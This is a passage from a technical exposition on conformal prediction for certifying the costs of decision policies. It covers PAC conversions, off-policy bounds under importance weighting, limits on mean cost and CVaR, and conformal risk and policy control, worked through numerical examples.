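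A second conversion ignores the Beta law and uses only the marginal guarantee. Let M = 1 − F(U) be the share of future episodes that cost more than U. M varies between datasets, and a conformal bound with error rate α keeps its average at or below α. M is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

P(M > ε) ≤ E[M]/ε ≤ α/ε.

To limit this probability to δ, the engineer sets α = δε. With δ = ε = 0.05, α is 0.0025, which gives a 99.75% conformal bound. This bound is finite only if (n + 1) × 0.0025 is at least 1, which requires at least 399 episodes.

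This method wastes a lot of data when episodes are independent. The highest of 399 costs falls below q(0.95) in about one in 770 million datasets, far less often than the permitted one in 20. The gap arises because Markov's inequality must also hold when M is just above 5% in one dataset out of 20 and zero in all the others, a case the Beta law rules out. More data doesn't fix this, because the bound approaches the 99.75% quantile instead of the 95% quantile. For policy A, the 99.75% quantile is 1000, so this method will almost never certify a budget of 25, even with a million episodes.

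Medarametla and Candès arrive at the same level for start-state quantiles. To bound the quantile at level q from above with error probability s, they use a conformal bound at level 1 − s(1 − q), which is again 99.75% when q = 0.95 and s = 0.05. If the bound for a state is below that state's 95% quantile, a new episode from the state exceeds the bound at least 5% of the time. Since at most 0.25% of all new episodes may exceed their bounds, the bound is too low with probability at most 0.25%/5% = 5%. A 99.75% bound that adapts to the starting state is therefore also an upper bound on the start-state quantile, with at most a 5% chance of error over datasets and starting states together, whereas the exact rank method gives no such guarantee.

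The third conversion replaces the binomial formula with Hoeffding's inequality. If a share ĵ of the n costs is above U, the bound is valid when

ĵ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ ε.

Even if no costs exceed U, this requires at least 600 episodes. Vovk states the correction in terms of the conformal level, lowering the error rate from ε to ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Because the conformal rule also counts the future episode, this version requires at least 639 episodes to give a finite bound. He also gives an inequality that is tighter for small error rates and requires only 189 episodes.

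| Method | Fewest episodes for a finite bound | Costs allowed above the bound, out of 1,000 | Quantile that the bound approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 95% conformal bound, no conversion | 19 | 49 | 95% |
| Exact ranks | 59 | 38 | 95% |
| Markov's inequality | 399 | 1 | 99.75% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 600 | 11 | 95% |

When the episodes are independent and come from the target policy, there is no reason to use anything but exact ranks. Hoeffding's inequality needs more episodes than Markov's to give a usable bound, but its bound becomes the tighter one well before 1,000 episodes.

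### PAC off-policy prediction

Markov's inequality works on a behaviour policy's log, where exact ranks can't be used directly, because it needs only marginal coverage. The weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues provides that coverage when the likelihood ratios are exact. The engineer computes the weighted bound at 99.75%, using the largest possible weight for the future episode so that the bound is a single number. For the bound to be finite, the log needs roughly 399 episodes times the largest weight, or about 3,990 episodes in the driving log, where fast episodes have a weight of 10.

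Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, largely avoid this drawback by making the log resemble data from the target policy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and here it means that with probability at least 1 − δ over the log, the interval misses at most a fraction ε of future outcomes. Like Taufiq and colleagues, they study single-step decisions.

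Their method starts with rejection sampling, which Lee and colleagues also use to match a changed distribution. Let w be the ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s), and let B be its largest value over all contexts and actions. The method keeps each logged example with probability w/B, which on average keeps one example in B.

The survivors are then divided into two parts. On one part, the engineer fits models that predict a low and a high quantile of the reward from the context. On the other part, which has size m, the method works out for each example how far the predicted range must widen on both sides to take in the actual reward. This number is negative if the reward is well inside the range. The method sorts the m numbers and finds the largest count j for which

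P(Bin(m, ε) ≤ j) ≤ δ.

It then widens every interval by the (m − j)-th smallest number. If m is too small for any j to qualify, the interval is infinite. This method applies the exact rank conversion to prediction errors, and it again needs 59 examples when ε = δ = 0.05. Wan and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for every log size and every distribution if the action probabilities are known and B is finite.

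They also prove a limit on how conservative the method is. When no two errors tie, the probability of meeting the target exceeds 1 − δ by at most a constant divided by √n, and for large logs the share of misses is probably only slightly below ε. The constants are large. With B = 2, ε = δ = 0.05 and half of the survivors used for calibration, the bound guarantees an excess below 5 percentage points only after about 4.6 million logged examples. The interval's validity doesn't depend on these constants. If the quantile models become accurate as the log grows, the intervals also approach the ones an engineer would choose if they knew the reward distribution exactly.

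Wan and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with continuous actions, using 2,000 logged examples, a coverage target of 80% and 1,000 repetitions. They compared it with the weighted intervals of Taufiq and colleagues and with a version of their own method that uses the ordinary conformal rank. Taufiq and colleagues' intervals generally covered less than 80%, because the simulation gave their method a reward model of the wrong form. Both versions of Wan and colleagues' method, which use rejection sampling, reached 80% in most cases. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.01 made coverage below 80% rarer and lengthened the intervals only moderately. The behaviour policy had to be estimated in these simulations, so the exact guarantee does not strictly cover the results.

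### From single decisions to whole episodes

Wan and colleagues leave decisions over several steps to future work. If the action probabilities are known, the same sampling works with w as the likelihood ratio of the whole episode and B as the largest such ratio, because the surviving episodes are still independent episodes of the target policy. But few logged episodes survive. If the ratio can be as high as 1.2 at each of 20 steps, B is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and one logged episode in 38 survives on average. The engineer then needs about 2,260 logged episodes to get 59 usable ones on average, and about 2,800 for a 95% chance of at least 59. In the earlier example with two actions per step and ratios of up to 2, getting 59 on average requires about 62 million.

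Rejection sampling is also random, so two engineers with the same log can get different bounds, as Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. An engineer who repeated the draw until the policy passed would lose the guarantee, so the engineer has to fix the random numbers in advance.

For comparison, Pournaderi uses a simpler rule from Park and colleagues that does not randomly discard episodes. No episode is more than B times as probable under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, so if at most a share ε/B of the behaviour policy's episodes exceed a cost, at most a share ε of the target policy's episodes do. The engineer can therefore apply exact ranks to the unweighted log with ε/B in place of ε. For the 20-step example, this takes 2,296 episodes, almost the same number as rejection sampling. As the log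 grows, however, the bound approaches a quantile of the behaviour policy's costs that may be far above the target policy's 95% quantile.

Pournaderi's own method keeps the weights. It takes the weighted quantile of the logged costs at a level slightly above 95% and works out how much to raise the level. The setting is one in which the inputs change distribution while the outcome for a given input does not. An episode's cost fits that description if we treat the whole episode as the input. The proof needs no bound that holds at every cost. If the weighted bound is too low, it must lie below one fixed quantile of the target policy, and this happens only when a single sum of independent terms is far from its mean. With a raised level of 1 − ε + γ, the probability of failure is at most

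exp( −nγ² / [ 2ε²w₂ + 2(1 − 2ε + 2γ)Λ + ⅔(εB + γ)γ ] ).

As before, w₂ is the average squared weight in the log. Λ is ε times the average weight of the most heavily weighted 5% of the target policy's episodes. The largest weight B appears only in the last term, which is usually small.

Pournaderi illustrates the benefit with a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the logged data and about 1% of the target population. Its members have a weight of 21, and everyone else's weight is just under 1. Rejection sampling would discard about 95% of the log because of these few cases. The table compares the methods on this example and on the driving log, with ε = δ = 0.05. For rejection sampling, it gives the log sizes at which 59 episodes survive on average.

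| Method | Driving log: fewest episodes | Rare subgroup: fewest episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling with exact ranks | 590 | about 1,240 |
| Exact ranks with ε/B | 598 | 1,257 |
| Pournaderi's weighted quantile | about 1,250 | about 675 |
| Weighted conformal bound with Markov's inequality | about 3,990 | about 8,400 |

In the driving log, 40% of the target policy's episodes have large weights, so Λ is as large as it can be and the weighted quantile does worse than rejection sampling. In the other example, only 1% of the target population has large weights, and the weighted quantile does better.

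An engineer can also cap the weights if they lower the target miss rate to compensate. In the subgroup example, capping every weight at 1 changes the implied distribution by about 1 percentage point, so the engineer aims for 4% misses instead of 5%. Rejection sampling then keeps nearly every example, and about 75 logged examples are enough. Mittal and Gupta capped the weights in their robot experiment without adjusting the target, and coverage fell.

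An uncorrected weighted conformal bound fails as often as an ordinary one. In simulations with 2,000 calibration points, Pournaderi found that the uncorrected weighted bound missed more than 5% of outcomes in about half of the datasets, while every corrected method kept such failures within its limit of 5% of datasets.

### How weighted coverage varies in large logs

A later paper works out a counterpart of the Beta law for weighted data. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that coverage in a large log is approximately normal around its target. The variance is

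[ ε²w₂ + (1 − 2ε)T ] / n,

where T is ε times the average weight of the target policy's costliest 5% of episodes. The size of the largest weight doesn't matter as long as w₂ is finite. If w₂ is infinite, coverage settles down more slowly than 1/√n.

In the driving example, the formula gives a larger variance than the earlier rule of thumb, which treats the 1,000 episodes as equivalent to about 229 of policy B's own. All of the costly episodes have a weight of 10, so T is 0.5. If energy use also varies a little from trip to trip, so that no two costs tie, the variance is about that of 103 unweighted episodes. The rule of thumb assumes that weights are unrelated to costs, so it underestimates the variance when the target policy takes expensive actions that the behaviour policy avoided.

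Estimating the action probabilities weakens some conversions more than others. For rejection sampling, Wan and colleagues prove that the permitted share of misses rises by at most half the average weight error, provided the estimated weights average 1. In the earlier example of an engineer with wrong action probabilities, the error amounted to 16 percentage points of coverage, so the guarantee would weaken from 5% misses to 21%. Markov's inequality divides the same error by ε. An error of 1 point of coverage then raises the chance of a bad bound from 5% to 25%, and an error of 16 points leaves no guarantee.

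Learning the action probabilities accurately enough can take more data than computing the bound. Wan and colleagues consider an engineer who has a finite list of candidate behaviour policies, including the true one, and picks the candidate under which the logged actions are most probable. With 100 candidates and ratios of at most 2, the engineer needs about 2.4 million training examples for their theorem to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the extra misses are at most 1 percentage point. The theorem may greatly overstate the number of examples needed, though.

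### Bounds that vary with the starting state

Wan and colleagues' interval adapts to the context, and an engineer can likewise build an upper cost bound U(x) for each starting state x. The exact rank conversion then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of future episodes cost no more than their own bounds. The guarantee limits only the overall share of episodes that exceed their bounds, and these misses can still cluster in particular starting states. In Vovk's spam experiment, the average miss rate was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for messages with many.

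A varying bound certifies a budget d directly only if U(x) is at most d for every possible starting state. An episode that costs more than d must then also exceed its own bound, and at most 5% of episodes do. If some bounds are above d, the engineer has to add the share of those states:

P(C > d) ≤ P(C > U(X)) + P(U(X) > d).

Suppose an electric car has a budget of 25, and 90% of its trips are short, with a bound of 12, while the other 10% are long, with a bound of 30. All the long trips could cost between 25 and 30 without exceeding their bound, which would count as a miss. Another 5% of trips could be short ones that miss their bound of 12 and also exceed 25. The certificate therefore allows up to 15% of trips to exceed the budget. To certify a 5% limit, the share of misses and the share of starting states with bounds above the budget d must add up to at most 5%, for example 3% and 2%.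 The engineer can estimate the second share from starting states without running the policy, but that estimate also needs a confidence bound.

A single bound for all states is simpler for certifying the budget and usually needs less data. Bounds that vary by state are more useful for deciding which episodes to run. If the operator sends the car out without extra charging only when U(x) is at most 25, and charges it further before a long trip, at most 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%, of the trips made without extra charging will exceed the budget.

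Calibrating each group separately takes more episodes. If patients fall into five age bands and we want 95% confidence that all five bounds are valid at once, we can allow each band an error probability of 1%. The highest of 90 costs in each band is then enough to serve as its bound, so the five bands need 450 episodes of the target policy in total.

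## Turning conformal bounds into limits on mean cost and tail risk

A bound on a cost quantile does not limit the mean by itself, because the few episodes above it can cost any amount. It does if costs have a cap. Suppose no episode costs more than D, and at most a share ε of episodes cost more than U. Counting every episode at or below U as if it cost U, and every other episode as if it cost D, can only overstate the mean, so

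μ ≤ U + ε(D − U).

The same counting works for CVaR. If ε is no larger than the tail share α, the worst α of episodes contain at most a share ε that cost D, and the rest cost at most U. Dividing by α gives

CVaR ≤ U + (ε/α)(D − U).

Both bounds are the tightest possible without more information, because a policy that costs U with probability 1 − ε and D with probability ε attains them.

Policy A has this shape. Its earlier bounds from 1,000 episodes, 38.6 for the mean and 583 for the CVaR of the worst 5%, come from these two formulas with U = 10, D = 1000 and ε = 2.9%. Hoeffding's inequality gave 68.5 for the mean on the same episodes, but that comparison overstates the conversion's advantage. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) also lists a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 45, and Gaffke's method matches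 the conversion's 38.6.

This calculation fixes U in advance and estimates ε. A tolerance bound instead fixes ε at 5% and takes U from the data. For policy A, the 962nd smallest of 1,000 costs is almost always 10, and the conversion then gives 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 59.5. This result is looser because it allows for 5% of episodes to cost 1,000, whereas the data support a limit of 2.9%.

For policy B, the tolerance bound equals the cap of 40, so the formula shows only that the mean is at most 40. Suppose we set U = 5 instead, and 400 of 1,000 episodes cost more than 5. The upper limit on that share is then 42.6%, and the mean is at most 5 + 0.426 × 35 = 19.9, the same as Gaffke's bound. The conversion can therefore work for policy B, but only with U far below the 95% quantile.

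### Several levels at once

A single cost level gives a loose bound on the mean when a policy has many possible costs. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40, the mean is 20, but the best single level, also 20, gives a bound of 30 even when the engineer knows the exceedance probability exactly. Nine evenly spaced levels lower the bound to 22. Hoeffding's inequality gives 21.5 from 1,000 episodes with an average cost of 20.

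With levels u₁ < u₂ < … < u_k and upper limits ε₁, …, ε_k on the shares of episodes above them, the bound becomes

μ ≤ u₁ + ε₁(u₂ − u₁) + ε₂(u₃ − u₂) + … + ε_k(D − u_k),

which is the worst-case mean inside a band like the one by Chandak and colleagues, with the 5% error rate again split between the levels.

Suppose that of 1,000 trips, 100 cost more than 10, 20 cost more than 50 and none cost more than 200, and that no trip can cost more than 1,000. The table gives 95% upper bounds from each level alone, and from all three together with the 5% error rate split equally among them.

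| Levels used | Bound on expected cost | Bound on CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 126 | 1000 |
| 50 | 77 | 600 |
| 200 | 202 | 248 |
| 10, 50 and 200 | 23 | 210 |

Only the combination certifies that the mean cost is within a budget of 25. With the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for sampling error alone would be 38.7, which exceeds the budget.

An engineer can also use every recorded cost as a level. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two bands of this kind, which simultaneously bound the mean, CVaR and every other weighted average of quantiles. One allows the same error at every cost. With 1,000 episodes that error is 4.3 percentage points. Adding it to policy A's 2% of costly episodes gives 6.3%, which is more than the 5% tail, so the CVaR bound is 1000. The other band, based on the Berk–Jones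 statistic, uses the Beta distribution of each rank and is tighter in the tails.

### Why marginal coverage is not enough

The limit on ε has to hold for the particular dataset used. Marginal coverage limits only the average of ε over datasets, and using that average in the formula can give a bound below the true mean.

Suppose a policy costs 1000 with probability 8% and 10 otherwise, so its mean cost is 89.2. The 95% conformal bound U from 19 episodes is the highest of their costs. In about 20% of datasets, all 19 episodes cost 10, so U is 10. Setting ε to 5% then gives a limit of 59.5, which is below the true mean. The conformal guarantee still holds because it applies to the average over datasets. In all other datasets U is 1000, which no episode can exceed, so the average chance that a new episode costs more than U is only 1.6%.

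When costs are never negative, μ is at most εD plus the average of U over datasets. But an engineer with one dataset has only one value of U, which may be far below that average.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction can also be extended to limit an expected cost directly, without going through a quantile. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system with an adjustable setting, where a more cautious setting never raises the cost of any case. An example would be an electric car's top speed, if driving more slowly always saved energy. Let Cᵢ(λ) be the cost of calibration trip i at setting λ. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

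[C₁(λ) + … + Cₙ(λ) + D] / (n + 1) ≤ d.

The next trip's expected cost is then at most d. To see why, suppose an engineer also knew the next trip's costs and chose the least cautious setting at which the average cost of all n + 1 trips is at most d. That choice doesn't depend on the order of the trips, and each is equally likely to be the next one, so the next trip's expected cost under that setting is at most d. The actual method uses D in place of the unknown cost, which can only make the setting more cautious, and a more cautious setting never raises the cost. If the cost is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

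The allowance for the unknown trip is small. Suppose the only choice is whether to run policy B, and not running it costs nothing. With 1,000 episodes run under policy B and an average cost of 19, the left-hand side is 19.02. With the weighted costs from the driving log, which can reach 400, it is 19.4, while Gaffke's bound was 23.7.

The guarantee holds only on average over calibration datasets. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy has a cost of 1000 with probability 5% and zero otherwise, so its mean cost is 50. In 13.5% of datasets of 39 episodes, every episode has zero cost. The left-hand side is then exactly 1000/40 = 25, so the method runs the policy even though its mean cost is twice the budget. The method doesn't run the policy for any other dataset, so the mean cost averaged over all datasets is only 6.8, which is within the budget.

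Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of polyp pixels missed, and the limit was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 calibration images each, the average loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the losses were roughly normally distributed across splits, about 45% of splits exceeded the limit, although part of the spread comes from the finite test sets.

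### Guarantees for the dataset in hand

The method of Bates and colleagues gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence, rather than on average over datasets. The engineer starts from the most cautious setting, computes a 95% upper confidence bound on the mean loss at each setting, and stops before the bound reaches the limit. The true mean loss can only rise as the settings become less cautious, so the method fails only if the engineer passes the setting where the true mean reaches the limit. This can happen only if the bound at that one setting is too low, which has a probability of at most 5%. The bounds therefore need no correction for multiple tests.

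In the example with 39 cost-free episodes, the 95% upper bound on the mean is about 74, which is too high to run the policy under this method. The method needs more data to be useful. In simulations at 90% confidence, Bates and colleagues needed about 1,000 calibration points to bring the bound within 10% of the true mean when the mean loss was a tenth of the maximum, and about 10,000 when it was a thousandth of the maximum.

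The stopping argument fails if a more cautious setting can sometimes raise the loss. Learn then Test covers this case, and its bounds also hold with a stated confidence. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method corrects for testing many settings, which usually makes its bounds looser. With 20 settings and the simplest correction, each test gets an error rate of 0.25% instead of 5%, and Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 episodes grows from 3.9% to 5.5% of the range of costs.

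All three methods require the cost of each calibration case at every setting. These costs are easy to compute for an image model, because changing its threshold doesn't change the image. They are harder to obtain for a policy. A car that drives more slowly may meet different traffic, so measuring its cost requires a simulator or new trips.

### Choosing how far to depart from a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, avoids this requirement by adjusting how often the policy takes each action, while the loss of each action stays the same. The method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is already within the limit, and a new policy π that someone has optimised for reward. It limits the likelihood ratio between them to β:

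π_β(a|x) is proportional to min{ π(a|x), β π₀(a|x) }.

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. In the driving example, suppose the safe policy takes the fast route 4% of the time and the new one, policy B, takes it 40% of the time. With β = 6, the two terms are 0.24 for the fast route and 0.6 for the slow one. The car then takes the fast route in 0.24/0.84 = 28.6% of trips, and the expected cost is 15, between the safe policy's 6.4 and policy B's 19.

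The expected loss can fall as β grows, so the proof of ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. Suppose the new policy raises the probability of a dangerous action from 10% to 30%, raises that of a harmless new action from 5% to 50%, and lowers that of the familiar safe actions from 85% to 20%. As β grows to 3, the dangerous action's share rises to 46%. Beyond 3, only the harmless new action's share can still grow, and the dangerous action's share falls to 30%.

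The method therefore searches upward from the smallest β and stops at the first failure. At each β, it weights the safe policy's recorded losses to represent π_β, adds an allowance for the unknown next loss, and checks the total against the limit. With a limit of 32% on dangerous actions and ample data, it would select a β of about 1.2, even though the unrestricted new policy would also meet the limit.

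If losses lie between 0 and D and the limit is d, the expected loss of the next action is at most

d + max(d, D − d) × s,

where s measures instability, as the average relative change in β when the engineer swaps one calibration example for another. With D = 1, d = 0.2 and s = 0.05, the guaranteed limit is 0.24. The likelihood-ratio limit makes π_β change smoothly with β, so the theorem needs no smoothness assumption about the environment. It does assume exact weights, and the experiments only estimated them. The loss also belongs to a single action. To control the cost of a whole episode, an engineer would have to treat the episode as one action, and its likelihood ratio would again multiply over the steps.

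Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments:

- The first tested their extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise or fall with the setting, and did not involve policy control. It removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5 answers to medical questions, limiting the share of remaining claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits, the false share stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, often many more.
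- The second chose which data points to label for a prediction model, on three datasets about robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Policy control held the share of forbidden choices to the target of 20% while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the limit.
- In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. Limits above 60% slightly improved on the uncontrolled search, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

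The last result supports the case for moderate control, but a safety rule would allow far fewer failures than this limit, which lets more than 60% of proposals fail.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a related guarantee when the setting changes the loss itself. According to Prinster and colleagues, this guarantee relies on the chosen setting changing little when one calibration example is left out.

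### Conformal control of CVaR

The 2022 paper on conformal risk control left open whether the approach could limit CVaR in the same averaged sense. Yeh and colleagues showed that it can, using a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }.

For any fixed t, the expression in braces is an expected value at least as large as the CVaR. Conformal risk control can therefore limit it by treating t + max(C − t, 0)/α as the cost. The engineer has to choose t without looking at the calibration data.

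For policy A with t = 10 and α = 0.05, an episode that costs 10 still counts as 10, and one that costs 1000 counts as 19,810. The mean of these new costs is 406, the true CVaR. With 20 costly episodes in 1,000, the conformal rule would accept any CVaR limit of at least 425, well below the confidence bound of 583. But 425 limits the CVaR of the next cost pooled over all calibration sets, so the setting chosen from a particular set may have a higher CVaR.

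Yeh and colleagues used the method to set the size of trades for a battery that buys and sells electricity. It kept the CVaR of financial losses within targets of 2, 5 and 10 for the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of cases. Training the price forecasts with the risk limit in place improved the average objective, which combines profit with battery wear and flexibility, by 7.2% to 22.6%. However, the cap on losses came from the highest values in the training and validation data, so a later loss could exceed it.

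Chen and colleagues instead aim for a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence. They filter a language model's answers by an automatic toxicity score, and choose the cut-off so that the CVaR of human toxicity ratings stays within a limit. They claim finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but the theorem for their main method holds only as the sample size tends to infinity. The method adds a normal margin to the estimated CVaR, so for policy A it can fail in the same way as the normal formula for the mean. If the sample contained no costly episode, the upper limit would be 10. The two bands described earlier do have finite-sample guarantees. In tests on 10,000 prompts, with a second scoring model standing in for human raters, all three versions kept CVaR within the limit, and the main method discarded the fewest answers.

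When conditions keep changing, there may be no fixed cost distribution to certify. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust the setting after every loss so that the CVaR of the losses recorded over a run approaches the target, whatever the sequence of losses. They used the method to divide a portfolio between shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, and the average of the worst 15% of daily losses stayed close to the 1% target. The proven bound on the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. For the worst 5% of losses, this bound falls below a tenth of the loss range only after about 1.3 million rounds. The guarantee applies to the run as a whole and sets no limit on the next loss.

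### When to convert and when to bound the mean directly

Conversion is most useful when the individual costs are missing. A log may record only whether each episode went over budget, or a supplier may publish a tolerance bound without the data behind it. The two-part formula then gives the best possible limit on the mean, but that limit is often weak. For example, Haroon and Fleming's certificates limit over-budget episodes in the training data to 25%. With a budget of 20 and a cost cap of 1,000, the mean cost across all the training episodes could still be as high as 265.

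When the individual costs are available, a direct bound on the mean is usually better because it uses their exact values, not just which levels they exceed. The conversion matches the direct bound for policy A only because that policy has two possible costs and the level separates them. For costs spread evenly between 0 and 40, more data cannot bring a one-level bound below 30, while a direct bound approaches the true mean of 20. A band over many levels justifies its extra width when the engineer also needs limits on breaches or CVaR from the same data.

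If nobody can justify a cap, neither route works without another assumption. Bates and colleagues suggest assuming a limit on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which is about 4.65 for policy A. An engineer who knew that ratio could bound policy A's mean at about 45 from the 1,000 episodes without a cap. But the engineer can't confirm the ratio from data, just as they can't confirm a cap.
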